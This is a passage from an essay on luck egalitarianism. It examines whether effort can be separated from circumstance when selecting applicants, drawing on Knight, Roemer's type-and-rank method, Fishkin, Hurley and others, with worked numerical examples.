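Philosophers are unlikely to settle these disputes soon, so Knight asks what justice requires in the meantime. A theory of justice could include a particular account of responsibility, such as Fischer and Ravizza's, but the theory would fail if that account turned out to be wrong. It could instead leave open which account is correct and reward people for whatever they are truly responsible for. This principle would still hold if hard determinism were true, because it would then imply only that nobody should be rewarded or punished on grounds of responsibility.

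Knight finds the second approach nearly right but too permissive, because some kinds of responsibility would not justify a reward. Perhaps Daniel's studying merits an interviewer's praise but no extra points. Other philosophers hold people responsible whenever doing so has good effects. J. J. C. Smart, for example, would blame a schoolboy who missed his homework through laziness but not one who found it too hard, because blame can change only the lazy boy's behaviour. A university that credited effort to encourage younger pupils would be reasoning in the same way. Knight objects that this rewards people for the effects of rewarding them rather than for what they did. He would reward people only for past acts that express their autonomous agency, and only where that kind of responsibility justifies a reward.

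A defender of the split could use Knight's approach to argue that doubt about free will makes no difference. If nobody is responsible, Ines and Daniel both have zero effort points, so they tie. If people are responsible, Daniel leads by 62 to 52. Daniel is therefore the better choice on effort as long as there is any chance that people are responsible.

The argument works only if the employer gives up nothing by choosing Daniel. If the employer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that people are responsible in the required sense, Daniel's expected lead on effort is one point, while Ines's lead on the test is still eight. The case for accepting a less qualified analyst weakens as this doubt grows. Knight also warns that people may lose benefits because of responsibility they only appear to have. Kit could suffer first from his father's violence and then from an employer who took his poor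 record as a sign of laziness.

Duff's *Leaving Nothing to Chance by Carl Knight* reviews a 2025 book in which Knight defends "all-luck" egalitarianism. According to the Stanford encyclopedia, all-luck egalitarians hold that unequal results of deliberate gambles are as unjust as other bad luck, because a gambler is responsible for betting but not for losing. On this view, the student who chose petroleum engineering just before the oil price collapsed would also suffer an injustice.

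### Roemer's age of consent

John Roemer, whose work on equal opportunity gives effort a central place, does not try to refute the regression principle. He calls himself a compatibilist in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity* (2023). He generally holds people responsible for actions they seem to have chosen through calm, conscious thought, even though science may eventually explain those actions by circumstances. He strongly opposed a collaborator's suggestion to treat brain scans as circumstances in a study of several countries. He reasoned that every action has a corresponding brain state, so finding one does not show whether the person was responsible. He would excuse someone on such evidence only if a causal theory of action supported doing so.

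Roemer expects that societies may hold people responsible for less as social science explains more. The points an employer credits to Daniel's effort today could therefore count as circumstance in twenty years, even though he studied the same evenings. This doesn't trouble Roemer, because he offers a policy tool, not a theory of responsibility. A planner who uses it adopts the society's own view of what people are responsible for. Roemer (2009) writes in *How to Equalize Opportunities* that "We do not need to solve the problem of free will" to propose such policies.

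Knight objects to this kind of move because a society can treat people as responsible when they are not. He names Roemer as a theorist who considers autonomy only where there are politically recognised obstacles to it. If most people in a country wrongly believed that poor children do badly because they are lazy, Roemer's planner would have to count those children's bad results as lack of effort. The moral case for separating effort from luck depends on what people really are responsible for, so public opinion cannot supply the missing premise.

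Roemer is stricter about children, and proposes an age of moral consent, below which nobody is responsible for what they do. Everything a child does before that age, including working hard, counts as circumstance. If the age were sixteen, a person's whole biography up to their sixteenth birthday would be a circumstance. Roemer also mentions a gradual version, in which children become more responsible with age and fully responsible at about eighteen.

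This greatly reduces what school grades can show about effort. Suppose a student's knowledge of mathematics grows by ten points a year between the ages of ten and eighteen, so that she scores 80 in her final examination. With an age of consent of sixteen, only the last two years can count, which leaves 20 points. With an age of eighteen, nothing counts. If responsibility rises steadily from zero at twelve to full at eighteen, those six years count for half their value on average, which leaves 30 points. Even these figures are upper limits, since teachers and parents also helped in the later years.

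A university might respond by looking only at progress since sixteen. If Ines went from 75 points at sixteen to 90 at eighteen, while Daniel went from 50 to 75, Daniel would come first because he gained 25 points and she gained 15. But progress after sixteen depends partly on what students already knew at sixteen, which Roemer counts as circumstance. A student who already had 95 points out of 100 could gain only five more, however hard she worked, and one who had never learned basic algebra might study for a year before his results improved at all.

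The same is true of the will to study. A diligent seventeen-year-old usually learned to be diligent as a child. By the regression principle, her work at seventeen is a matter of luck because its causes are. Roemer can count it as effort only because, as a compatibilist, he does not require people to be responsible for the causes of their choices. Arneson similarly describes a "canonical moment" at the start of adulthood, from which society treats people as fully responsible for their choices. A fixed age is convenient for policy, as it is for voting, but it does not show that people's choices suddenly depend less on their upbringing at that age.

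An employer considering a forty-year-old could examine more than twenty years of adult conduct. Much of that record would still reflect childhood, because grades at eighteen affect who goes to university and who gets a first job. Roemer recognises that what people achieve by sixteen may severely limit what they can achieve by thirty, but he does not think this is a reason to lower the age of consent. He would have the state pay for early education and support parental leave so that nearly all children have good skills by sixteen. The state would also compensate adults for the disadvantages that remain.

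## Can effort and circumstance be separated in one person?

Suppose Daniel is responsible for at least some of his evenings of study. His employer still has to find out how much those evenings contributed to his qualifications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a useful starting example that involves only talent and effort. In it, four people named Adam, Beatrice, Claude and Dorothy receive rewards that add up to 80.

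| | Adam | Beatrice | Claude | Dorothy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | Low | High | Low | High |
| Effort | Low | High | High | Low |
| Actual reward | 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Reward with luck cancelled | 17.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 17.5 |

For simplicity, the example assumes that talent is entirely luck and effort involves none. Cancelling luck then means that people who tried equally hard get the same reward and people who tried harder get more. The last row meets both conditions, but so would other figures, as the encyclopedia acknowledges. Rewards of 15 and 25 would be at least as natural, because high effort adds 10 to the actual reward whether or not a person is talented. Claude gets 10 more than Adam, and Beatrice gets 10 more than Dorothy. The two conditions determine who should get more than whom, but not how much more. An employer with jobs to fill may need only the order, and would rank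 Beatrice and Claude equally, ahead of Adam and Dorothy.

### When effort depends on talent

People often work harder at things they are good at. A girl who sings in tune gets applause and practises more, while her tone-deaf brother gives up after a term. Talent and effort are non-separable when a person would have made a different effort if their talent had been different. Circumstances can affect effort in the same way.

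The Stanford encyclopedia complicates the example by adding how hard each person would have worked with different talents. Adam, who lacks talent, would have worked hard if he had it, and Beatrice, who has talent, would have made little effort without it. Claude would have worked hard and Dorothy would have made little effort whatever their talents. The actual talents, efforts and rewards are the same as before, but it is no longer clear which rewards would cancel luck, because Adam can say that he differs from Beatrice only in having been unlucky.

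One response is to count only the effort people actually made. Beatrice and Claude then still get 22.5 each, and Adam and Dorothy get 17.5 each. Peter Andre estimates that about 40 per cent of Americans judge this way. Adam could object that his lack of talent, which is bad luck, made him try less hard. Perhaps nobody wanted his skills, so working hard at them would have made less sense for him than for Beatrice. The employer would be correcting for his low talent but not for its effect on his effort.

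The other response is to average each person's effort over the situations they might have been in. If high effort counts as 1 and low effort as 0, Claude averages 1, Adam and Beatrice average a half, and Dorothy averages 0. On the same scale of rewards, Claude would get 22.5, Adam and Beatrice 20 each, and Dorothy 17.5. Beatrice can now object that she worked as hard as Claude but gets less because of what she would have done in a situation she never faced. Adam also gets 2.5 more than Dorothy, although he did no more than she did.

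The averages also depend on which situations the employer includes. Suppose there are five levels of talent instead of two, and Adam would work hard at every level except the lowest, which is his actual level. His average rises from 0.5 to 0.8, although nothing about Adam has changed. The employer would have to decide how many levels to consider, and whether an unlikely level should count as much as a likely one. For Daniel, the situations might include growing up with a private tutor, on a farm or in another country.

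Averaging also conflicts with several leading accounts of responsibility. Susan Hurley held that responsibility depends on the events that actually led to an act. Times Higher Education's *Just deserts come with a topping of luck* (2003), a review of her book, contrasts this with accounts that require the person to have had an alternative. On Hurley's account, Beatrice is responsible for the work she did, regardless of what she would have done with less talent.

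A defender of averaging could reply that Beatrice's effort was caused by her talent, for which she isn't responsible. But this reply relies on the regression principle, which also applies to Claude, since he didn't choose the causes of his persistence. Applied to everyone, the principle seems to rule out unequal rewards, as the Stanford encyclopedia points out.

According to the encyclopedia, non-separability does not refute luck egalitarianism, although both responses to non-separability create problems. More information about the four people would not help an employer choose between them, because the example already specifies what each person did and would have done. The employer has to decide whether responsibility depends only on what a person actually did or also on what they would have done.

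### Dividing the credit

An employer who decides to count only actual effort still has to work out how much it added to a person's qualification. This is difficult, as an invented example shows. Suppose qualification is circumstance multiplied by effort, q = c × e, and both start at 1, so q is 1. Better teaching then raises c to 2, and more study raises e to 3. Now q is 6, a gain of 5 points.

If we change circumstance first, the better teaching raises q from 1 to 2 and the extra effort then raises it from 2 to 6, so effort accounts for 4 of the 5 points. If we change effort first, the extra effort raises q from 1 to 3 and the better teaching then raises it from 3 to 6, so effort accounts for only 2 of the 5 points.

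| Order of change | Points due to circumstance | Points due to effort |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstance first | 1 | 4 |
| Effort first | 3 | 2 |
| Average of the two | 2 | 3 |

Averaging the two orders gives 3 points to effort. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among the partners. Better teaching alone would have added 1 point, and extra study alone 2. The other 2 points appeared only because the person had both, and the average gives one to each cause. This even split is a convention rather than a finding about what effort did. A selector could instead give both points to effort, on the ground that teaching is wasted on someone who does not study, or both to circumstance, because the person did nothing to get a better teacher.

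Using the order in which the changes happened would not solve the problem. Suppose two students both get a new teacher and both start studying harder. One gets the teacher in January and starts studying harder in March, while the other starts studying harder in January and gets the teacher in March. By the summer they have had the same teaching, done the same work and reached the same score, yet one would get 4 points for effort and the other 2.

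In this example, we know the formula, both starting values, both final values and what q would have been for any other combination, so we would learn nothing more from a better test. We still can't say how many points effort contributed without choosing a rule for sharing the credit.

An employer could avoid the problem by comparing effort instead of points, as with Ines's 41 hours of study and Daniel's 74, if it had a measure of effort that circumstance had not already affected. Such a measure is hard to find in real lives, because circumstance and effort affect each other for years before anyone applies for a job.

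### The circus family

Arif Khan and colleagues describe a child born into a family of circus performers. The child is lucky to have the chance to learn the family business. The child also has a talent for acrobatics and practises, which takes responsible effort. The family sees this and gives the child more help, which is more good luck, and the child responds by practising harder. Arif Khan and colleagues attribute the child's eventual success to both birth and work, and conclude that nobody can separate the part of the child's skill that comes from effort from the part that comes from luck.

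Two causes can reinforce each other and still be traced separately, so the story alone doesn't prove that effort and circumstance are inseparable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the child practises alone for 2 hours a week and the family coaches for 2. Each year the child adds half an hour of weekly practice for every weekly hour of coaching in the previous year, and the family adds half an hour of coaching for every hour of practice. After three years, practice and coaching have each reached 6.75 hours a week. If the family had offered no coaching at the start, practice would have reached 3.5 hours. If the child had done no practice at the start, it would have reached 3.25. These add up to 6.75, so we can trace every hour of practice to either the child's initial practice or the family's initial coaching.

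This works only because each side's response is a simple addition. If coaching multiplied the effect of practice, we would again need a rule for sharing the credit. Even with simple addition, the calculation doesn't settle how many hours the child should get credit for. The child did all 6.75 hours of practice, but 3.25 of them would not have happened without the family's early coaching. Similarly, 3.25 of the family's 6.75 hours of coaching, which a selector would normally treat as circumstance, were a response to the child's own early practice.

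Arif Khan and colleagues also doubt that we need to separate the two causes in a case like this. They see nothing wrong in itself with acrobats raising acrobats or farmers passing on their trade. They think separation is clearly necessary only when circumstances affect access to a wide range of desirable positions. A circus upbringing gives a child an advantage in one unusual career, whereas Ines's mathematics tutor gave her an advantage in insurance, engineering, medicine and much else, so her case is closer to the kind that concerns them. But an advantage that broad probably also affected her confidence, ambitions and choice of friends, and through them how hard she worked, so effort and circumstance may be hardest to separate in the cases where separating them matters most.

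### Fishkin on how people develop

In his 2014 book *Bottlenecks*, the American law professor Joseph Fishkin makes a more general argument based on how people develop. Albertsen's (2015) review of the book, *Joseph Fishkin*, explains that Fishkin thinks philosophers are wrong to discuss talent and effort as if each could be isolated. Fishkin denies that any talent is truly natural, because genes and environment interact from the start. A person's abilities affect which opportunities come next, and those opportunities develop new abilities and ambitions. Brookings' *Bottlenecks*, a short statement of the book's argument, describes what we call merit as partly "the accumulated results of our past interactions with opportunities and advantages".

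On this account, even circumstance is hard to define without mentioning the person. Fishkin (2014), in *What is equal opportunity?*, imagines a state that takes all children from their parents and raises them together in an orphanage. One child needs glasses, and another needs an assistant's help to concentrate. The same classroom would not give these children equal opportunities, because a short-sighted child learns less from the same blackboard. An employer who looked up Daniel's school would therefore know only part of what his schooling had been like for him.

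Circumstances also affect what people want. Fishkin describes a girl who could have won an Olympic gold medal in the giant slalom if she had grown up in Utah with parents who loved winter sports. Instead, she grows up in Florida, where nobody she knows is interested in skiing. As Fishkin puts it, "The ambition was never formed." A selector for the ski team who counted only effort would give her no credit. Unlike Andre's badly paid workers, who knew about the task and decided to do less of it, she never made a decision about skiing.

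The economist Steven Durlauf told Fishkin a similar story on a 2025 episode of The Inequality Podcast. A professor at the University of North Dakota had grown up on a Native American reservation and studied at Arizona State University. When one of his teachers suggested medical school, he replied, "I didn't know Indians can be doctors." The teacher arranged for him to meet a Native American physician, and he went on to earn a medical degree. He surely worked hard, but he might never have started if his teacher had not suggested it.

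In the same episode, Fishkin objected to Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, arguing that "talent and effort turn out to be inseparable from circumstances of birth". He added that contests meant to reward talent and effort often reproduce those circumstances.

Fishkin's argument is also an objection to setting an age from which effort starts to count, as Roemer does with his age of consent and Arneson with his canonical moment. According to Brookings, there is "no fair place to put the starting gate", because a person's results at each stage become their opportunities at the next. Roemer could accept this, since he lets each society decide the age.

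Fishkin shows that effort always depends partly on circumstances, but the degree may vary. Suppose twin sisters share a bedroom, have the same grades at the same school, and both want to become nurses. If one revises for the entrance examination while the other watches television, it is reasonable to attribute most of the difference in their results to effort. This comparison works because the sisters' lives are so alike, and we could learn much less by comparing Ines and Daniel in the same way.

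### Other people's choices

Many of the circumstances in these examples are other people's choices. An economist writing in Boston Review (2023) gives the examples of parents, teachers and company executives, whose choices become circumstances for their children, pupils and workers. Choices also affect strangers through markets. When people with high incomes choose to buy homes in a district, rents rise and poorer tenants have to leave.

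Ines's parents may have worked overtime to pay for the tutor. A luck egalitarian who lets them keep the reward for their effort also lets them spend it, and what they buy is luck for Ines. This creates a conflict between what the parents may do and what Daniel can fairly expect. The conflict does not by itself prevent an employer from isolating Ines's own effort, since the tutor is clearly a circumstance for her. Isolating her effort is harder if her parents paid for the tutor only because she had already shown that she would work.

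Hurley noticed that other people's choices affect every comparison, even when each person is fully responsible for what they have. Lang (2015), in *How Interesting is the “Boring Problem” for Luck Egalitarianism?*, explains her point with two people, Ernest and Bertie. Ernest's choices earn him X, and Bertie's earn him X + Y. Ernest is responsible for having X, but neither is responsible for the gap of Y, because neither controls what the other does. Hurley called this the "Boring Problem" because she thought it obvious and uninteresting. She also suggested luck egalitarians could reply that nobody needs to be responsible for the difference as long as each person is responsible for their own position.

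Lang doubts that this is enough. The theory is meant to prevent people from being worse off than others because of factors beyond their control, and Bertie's choices are beyond Ernest's control. The difficulty is greater when people compete for a single job. If Daniel has 62 points for effort, he beats Ines, who has 52, but loses to a third applicant who has 65. He did the same work in both cases, so even a perfect measure of effort would leave his success depending on who else applied.

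### Is there a fact about what someone would have done?

Several of these arguments depend on what people would have done in other lives, and Hurley doubted that such questions always have an answer. *The Politics of Good Fortune* (2003), a libertarian review in the Mises Review, quotes her reasoning. To remove the luck that makes people worse off than they might have been, we must know both that they aren't responsible for what they have and "what they would be responsible for instead". Hurley thought that in many cases "the answer is simply indeterminate".

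A critic who says that we cannot tell what someone would have done might mean one of three things. The first is that the answer may exist but be unknown, and better evidence helps with questions of this kind. For example, there is probably a particular grade that Daniel would have got if his school had hired a mathematics teacher for his final term, even though nobody can now find out what it is. Andre's experiment shows that such questions can have definite answers, because his workers had committed in advance to a number of tasks at each rate of pay.

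The answer may instead be an imprecise range. Suppose we ask what Daniel would have scored on the insurance company's test if he had gone to "a good school". Schools differ, and so do opinions about which of them are good. Perhaps he would have scored 78 at one and 88 at another. More research into Daniel's life would not reduce this range to one number, because the question doesn't specify a school. We can still tell that he would have beaten an applicant who scored 76, but not whether he would have beaten Ines, who scored 82.

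There may be no answer to how hard someone would have studied in a very different life. Philosophers usually judge what would have happened by considering the possible situation most like the real one, apart from the change in question. This works well if the change is an extra term of teaching, because almost everything else about Daniel stays the same, but it works badly if we ask how hard he would have studied had he grown up in a circus, with another language, different friends and different abilities. He is studious in some versions of that life and not in others that are equally plausible, and his actual life gives us no reason to pick one. If the question has no answer, an employer can't discover one, and any points awarded for it would be arbitrary.

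Hurley claims only that there is no answer in many cases. When Fishkin calls effort and circumstance inseparable, he could mean either that nobody can know how much of a person's success is due to effort or that there is nothing to know. His examples do not settle which, and the circus story is compatible with both. The multiplication example is more definite, because it gives every fact about what would have happened and there is still no fact about effort's share of the gain.

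A luck egalitarian could answer that taking Hurley's doubt seriously would undermine much more than luck egalitarianism. On one common account, an event harms people to the extent that they would have been better off without it. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that this account faces a problem of its own if physical processes involve chance. Yet courts award damages for lost earnings to children who were injured before they had chosen a career, and accept that a reasonable estimate will be rough. A rough estimate is less useful to an employer choosing between two applicants with close scores, because a small change in the estimate can change who is hired.

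Luck egalitarians concerned with income can also avoid the question. Times Higher Education notes that most of them start from equality and ask whether people's choices justify departing from it, rather than trying to work out what everyone would have had without luck. Lang likewise thinks they can reasonably compare Ernest's income with what Bertie actually earns, because only actual inequalities need correcting. A tax authority could therefore reduce an inequality that doesn't result from anyone's choices without having to work out what people would have earned in different circumstances. An employer who takes 30 points off Ines's score for her tutor does have to work this out, because the deduction is a claim that she would have scored 30 points lower without one.

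### What if responsible effort is rare?

Albertsen accepts for the sake of argument Fishkin's view that, as people develop, opportunities influence their efforts and ambitions so thoroughly that nobody can separate the two. If this means that there is no genuine effort, luck egalitarians could take that into account. They believe that people's positions should not reflect their circumstances, and they can still ask what this requires if circumstances explain everything. Albertsen expects the answer to involve balancing many considerations, and points out that Fishkin's own theory does too.

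This reply works best if genuine effort does not exist. If it does exist but nobody can isolate it, luck egalitarians cannot simply default to equal shares. The Stanford encyclopedia reports that Cohen thought equality could be as unfair as inequality when it does not match people's choices. Claude, who would have worked hard in any circumstances, would have a complaint if he got the same as Dorothy, but the complaint may be small if responsible effort is rare. If he deserves 21 of the 80 units of reward and an equal division gives him 20, he loses one unit. A society might accept that loss to avoid having to judge everyone's character.

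A small error in measuring effort can change who gets hired, because each applicant either gets the job or does not. Suppose that responsible effort accounts for only 5 of Daniel's 74 points and 3 of Ines's 82. An employer who counted only effort would hire Daniel on a two-point difference and ignore the other 69 of his points and 79 of hers. If the employer overestimated Ines's effort by three points, she would wrongly get the job.

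## Does ranking people against others with the same background avoid the problem?

An employer can credit Daniel's effort without working out how many of Ines's 82 points came from her tutor. John Roemer compares each person only with people of the same background. Suppose Daniel, with 74, scored higher than 95 per cent of people who went to schools like his, while Ines, with 82, scored higher than 60 per cent of people who had private tutors. By Roemer's measure, Daniel made more effort, despite his lower score.

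### Types and ranks

Roemer first proposed the method in 1993 as a tool for an "egalitarian planner", an official who chooses policies for a whole society. In his 2023 account, the planner makes four decisions. She chooses an objective, such as income or life expectancy, and lists the circumstances that affect it. She sorts the population into types, which are groups of people who share those circumstances. She also decides which policies to consider, such as different income taxes.

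Roemer gives an example with five circumstances. Sex, race and a rural or urban upbringing have two values each, and IQ and parental income have four each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 128 types. In a population of about a million, the average type has about 8,000 members. Roemer is fairly confident that in groups that large, the spread of incomes within a type reflects the type's circumstances and not chance.

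People of the same type end up with different incomes, and Roemer attributes those differences to effort. He can't compare hours of work directly between types, because circumstances affect how hard people work. He therefore treats the distribution of effort within a type as a circumstance too. If most pupils at a school leave at sixteen, no single pupil caused this, and Roemer would not hold any of them responsible for belonging to a group that studies little.

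In a lecture published in 2002, Roemer illustrated this with two types. Effort is spread evenly from 1 to 2 in the advantaged type and from 0.25 to 1.25 in the disadvantaged type. An effort of 1.25 puts someone at the top of the disadvantaged type, but it would put them above only a quarter of the advantaged type. Roemer measures how hard people have tried by their rank within their type.

In his 2023 account, Roemer applies this method to Jack, a white man from an advantaged background, and Jill, a black woman from a disadvantaged one. Each earns more than about 60 per cent of the people who share their circumstances. Roemer concludes that they have made the same degree of effort, even if Jack spent many more hours studying. He adds that this conclusion is sensible only if we have a causal theory of why Jill's circumstances made it harder for her to study.

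The planner does not need to observe effort. Hild and Voorhoeve (2004), in *Equality of Opportunity and Opportunity Dominance*, explain that Roemer at first ranked people by one kind of behaviour, such as years of schooling, and later by the outcome itself. The later version relies on three assumptions, which Roemer set out in his lecture: a person's degree of effort is their rank within their type, more effort always brings a better outcome, and effort explains all remaining differences once type and policy are fixed.

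Let vₜ(π, φ) be the outcome for people at rank π within type t under policy φ. Opportunities are equal when vₛ(π, φ) = vₜ(π, φ) for all types s and t and every rank π. People at the 60th centile, for example, would then do equally well whatever their type. People at the 90th centile would still do better than people at the 10th, because Roemer accepts inequality within types.

Real governments can't expect to achieve this fully, so Roemer needs a way to choose among imperfect policies. His usual rule is to find the lowest outcome among the types at each rank, average these lowest outcomes over all ranks, and choose the policy with the highest average. In symbols, the planner chooses the policy φ that maximises ∫₀¹ minₜ vₜ(π, φ) dπ.

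### Ten applicants

Suppose ten people apply to a company's training scheme and take the same test. Five have a parent who went to university (type A), and five do not (type B).

| Rank within type | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 75 |
| 2 | 80 (Owen) | 65 (Leila) |
| 3 | 70 | 55 |
| 4 | 60 | 45 |
| 5 | 50 | 35 |

Type A scores 15 points more than type B at every rank. Suppose that, before the test, a government could have paid for either a programme that added 6 points to every type B score or one that added 8 points to every type A score. The type A programme would have raised the average of all ten scores by 4 points, compared with 3 for the type B programme. Roemer's rule favours the type B programme, because it would have raised the average of the lower scores at each rank from 55 to 61. The government can apply this rule without judging how hard Owen or Leila tried.

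A selector who filled places by these ranks would be judging that. If the scheme has four places, ranking by score admits the applicants with 90, 80, 75 and 70. Ranking within types admits the top two from each type, who have 90, 80, 75 and 65. Leila, with 65, replaces the type A applicant who scored 70, and the average score of those admitted falls only slightly, from 78.75 to 77.5. The selector has corrected for parental education without estimating how many points anyone owed to their parents. Universities that admit the best pupils from each school use a similar idea.

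With three places, the method doesn't determine who gets the last one. The applicants with 90 and 75 get in, but Owen and Leila are both second in their types. Choosing Owen for his higher score would bring back the advantage that the types were supposed to remove, while choosing Leila because she had fewer advantages would correct for her background twice.

The selector could toss a coin, which would give Owen and Leila the same chance. Roemer and Trannoy describe full equality of opportunity as a situation in which members of each type face the same chances, but a lottery among all ten applicants would also meet that description. To prefer people with high ranks, the selector has to assume that greater effort should bring a greater reward, and Roemer and Trannoy say they have no theory of how much greater. They reject Aristotle's answer, that rewards should be proportional to effort, because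 it depends on the units we use to measure them.

Ranks also don't show how far apart people's scores are. If Leila had scored 56, only one point more than the next person in her type, she would still tie with Owen and take a place from the applicant who scored 70.

The result also depends on which circumstances the selector lists. Suppose the company adds growing up in the countryside to its list. Everyone in type A grew up in a town, but type B now divides into a town group, with scores of 75 and 55, and a country group, with scores of 65, 45 and 35. Leila moves from second in her type to first. The three places go to the applicants with 90, 75 and 65, and Owen loses his place, although his and Leila's scores and work have not changed. The applicant with 45 also overtakes the one with 55, because she now ranks second of three and the other ranks last of two.

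In groups this small, the definition of rank affects who gets in. The result above uses the share of a type that scored no higher than the applicant, so everyone who is first in their type is at 100 per cent. If the company counted only the share that scored lower, Leila would be at 67 per cent, Owen at 60 per cent and the applicant with 75 at 50 per cent, because he is one of only two people in his type and scored higher than the other. Owen would then get in instead of the applicant with 75.

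Roemer can answer that he intends types to have thousands of members, in which case the two definitions give almost the same result. A selector could follow him by ranking Leila against everyone in the country who shares her circumstances. This would also correct for applicants seldom being typical of their type. If the five type B applicants were the five best of a thousand type B school-leavers, even the one who scored 35 would be in the top half per cent of her type, although she comes last in the table. A university might be able to get these ranks from national examination results, but a company that wrote its own test would have only its applicants' scores.

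### Who writes the list?

Roemer lets each society decide what people are responsible for, so his method has no single correct list of circumstances. A country that holds people responsible for less will list more circumstances and compensate for more. Knight's objection that a society can be wrong about this also applies here. If most people in Leila's country thought that growing up in a village made no difference, her rank would show less effort than in a country where most people thought it did.

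Roemer thinks his terms at least make disagreements clearer, such as the one over American affirmative action. Some opponents believe medical schools should admit the applicants with the most predicted merit, so they reject equal opportunity as he defines it. Others accept the general idea but think the relevant circumstance is socio-economic disadvantage, not race, so they disagree with supporters of affirmative action only about which circumstances should count. Roemer notes that universities have mostly changed their policies in response to this second group.

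A legislature can vote on which circumstances should affect school budgets, but an insurance company has no such vote to guide it in deciding which circumstances to count when it hires. Two companies could reject different people while both said they were rewarding effort. A company could copy a list of circumstances from public policy, but lawmakers may have chosen that list for another purpose. For example, Roemer lets a health ministry treat income as a circumstance, although people are partly responsible for their incomes, because the ministry's job is to stop income from affecting how long people live. An employer who used the ministry's list would be excusing applicants for something they may have brought about themselves.

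### Luck that is not on the list

Any influence the planner leaves off the list counts as effort. Hild and Voorhoeve call "effort" a misnomer for these influences, which can include innate ability. Roemer conceded in a footnote to his lecture that "our method is wanting in not distinguishing between luck and effort".

He also called the assumption that effort explains the remaining differences politically conservative, because it attributes too much to effort. The policies he computes therefore compensate disadvantaged types too little. A planner who knows the direction of the error can allow for it, for example by treating the recommended spending as a minimum. But the direction is unknown for any one applicant. Leila's rank overstates her effort if her neighbour, a retired mathematics teacher, helped her, and understates it if she had a fever on the day of the test.

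Luck of this kind may matter little for comparisons between types. If good and bad luck are equally common in both, the 15-point gap in the table still shows the effect of the listed circumstances. But luck can put applicants of the same type in the wrong order even if it cancels out on average. Suppose one type B applicant's effort was worth 60 points and bad luck lowered her score to 50, while another's effort was worth 50 points and good luck raised his score to 60. He would rank above her even though her effort was worth more.

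Jenkins, in *Effort as Responsibility*, doubts that luck averages out even within a large type, because many lucky events have lasting effects. A child who happens to see the astronomer Carl Sagan on television may become fascinated by the universe, study harder for years and choose a different career. Roemer's method would treat those years of study as effort, although another child of the same type might have studied just as hard after seeing the programme.

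Roemer's remedy is to measure more circumstances. Sweden's records allow researchers to distinguish over a thousand types and still have enough people in each to compare. Jenkins objects that a planner who tried to include influences such as an inspiring neighbour or an attentive relative would end up with one person in each type. Each yes-or-no circumstance doubles the number of types, so twenty of them produce 1,048,576. A population of a million would then have about one person per type, and someone alone in a type can't be ranked against anyone.

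The planner therefore has to limit the number of types, since the ranks mean little when there are too many. But using only a few types counts a lot of luck as effort. A moderate number may be best for estimating how far apart the types are, but those types won't necessarily reflect the circumstances that mattered most to Leila.

### When equal ranks hide different efforts

Even a very good list would not settle whether people with the same rank are equally responsible for what they achieved. Jenkins discusses an example from Roemer's 1995 Boston Review essay, "Equality and Responsibility", about who should pay for smoking-related disease. Roemer imagines one type made up of black male steelworkers and another of white female college professors. He judges how responsibly people behave by comparing how much they smoke with how much others in their type smoke.

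Jenkins asks us to imagine two of the steelworkers. One likes company, spends his evenings among heavy smokers and limits himself to a couple of cigarettes while the others smoke a pack each. The other prefers to go home alone and doesn't smoke, because nobody around him encourages it. The solitary man ranks as more responsible, but the sociable man had to restrain himself. Among the professors, the sociable one has friends who don't smoke, and the solitary one smokes to relieve stress. A planner could not solve this by listing sociability as a circumstance that makes people smoke, since its effect depends on the company they keep.

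Jenkins also compares two students near the bottom of their types, one at a school in a poor district and the other at a leading private school. The private school student may simply be idle. The student in the poor district is unusually sensitive to the lack of jobs in her town and sees no point in studying, although classmates in the same position carry on. Jenkins does not think we must excuse her, but he doubts that her low rank measures the same failure as the private school student's. The planner could try to add her sensitivity to the list, but Jenkins asks whether it is legitimate to classify people by how well they cope with injustice.

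The same difficulty arises for Adam, who lacks talent and makes little effort but would have worked hard if he had been talented. Suppose we divide the Stanford encyclopedia's four people into types by talent. Claude ranks ahead of Adam in the low-talent type, and Beatrice ranks ahead of Dorothy in the high-talent type. Claude and Beatrice therefore tie for first in effort, as they would if we counted only the effort each person actually made. Roemer's method corrects for a circumstance that lowers effort across a whole type. Here each type has one person who worked hard and one who didn't, so the method makes no correction and doesn't answer Adam's complaint.

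Hurley returned to Roemer's theory in *Roemer on Responsibility and Equality* (2002). According to Jenkins, she and the philosopher Mathias Risse object that people do not control their own rank, because it depends on what others in their type do. If the type B applicant with 75 had not applied, Leila would have been first in her type and sure of one of the three places, instead of tying with Owen for the last one.

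Roemer replied in 2003 that people control their own effort, though not other people's. In a large type, anyone can reach a higher rank by doing more. This is a good answer to the case of the missing applicant, because adding or removing one person hardly changes a rank among 8,000. It is less convincing when many people change their effort at once. If everyone else in Leila's type starts studying an extra hour a week, her rank falls even though she studies as much as before.

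Ranking people can also affect how much effort is worth making. A review of Roemer's 1998 book in Times Higher Education describes a runner in second place who can't catch the leader and is far ahead of third. If the prizes depend only on position, the runner might as well slow down. When each type gets two of the four places, Leila needs only to beat the person who scored 55. If she knows she is well ahead, she can stop studying, while the person in second place in a type with closer scores has to keep going. We could then learn little from their equal ranks about who tried harder.

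Hurley also distinguished rewarding people for effort from giving them what they are responsible for. Someone who thinks of a simple way to cut a company's costs may be responsible for a large saving after very little effort. A selector who ranks people by outcome would call this a high degree of effort, which is not what the word normally means. Roemer could avoid the word and only compare what people in the same circumstances achieved, but he would then need another reason to think that the comparison shows what they are responsible for.

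Hurley's doubt about whether we can say what people would have done in other lives has less force against Roemer. As Jenkins points out, Roemer compares how people responded to circumstances they actually faced. We can find Daniel's rank without knowing how hard he would have studied with a private tutor. This is an advantage over averaging his effort across lives he never had.

### Circumstance and character together

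Hild and Voorhoeve raise a statistical objection that applies when people in different types also differ in ways for which they are responsible. They imagine a population split into three equal groups. People in the first group know the risks of smoking, care little about their health and smoke 10 to 20 cigarettes a day. People in the second know the risks, care about their health and smoke 0 to 5. People in the third also care about their health, but they underestimate the danger because of a misleading advertising campaign, and they smoke 5 to 15.

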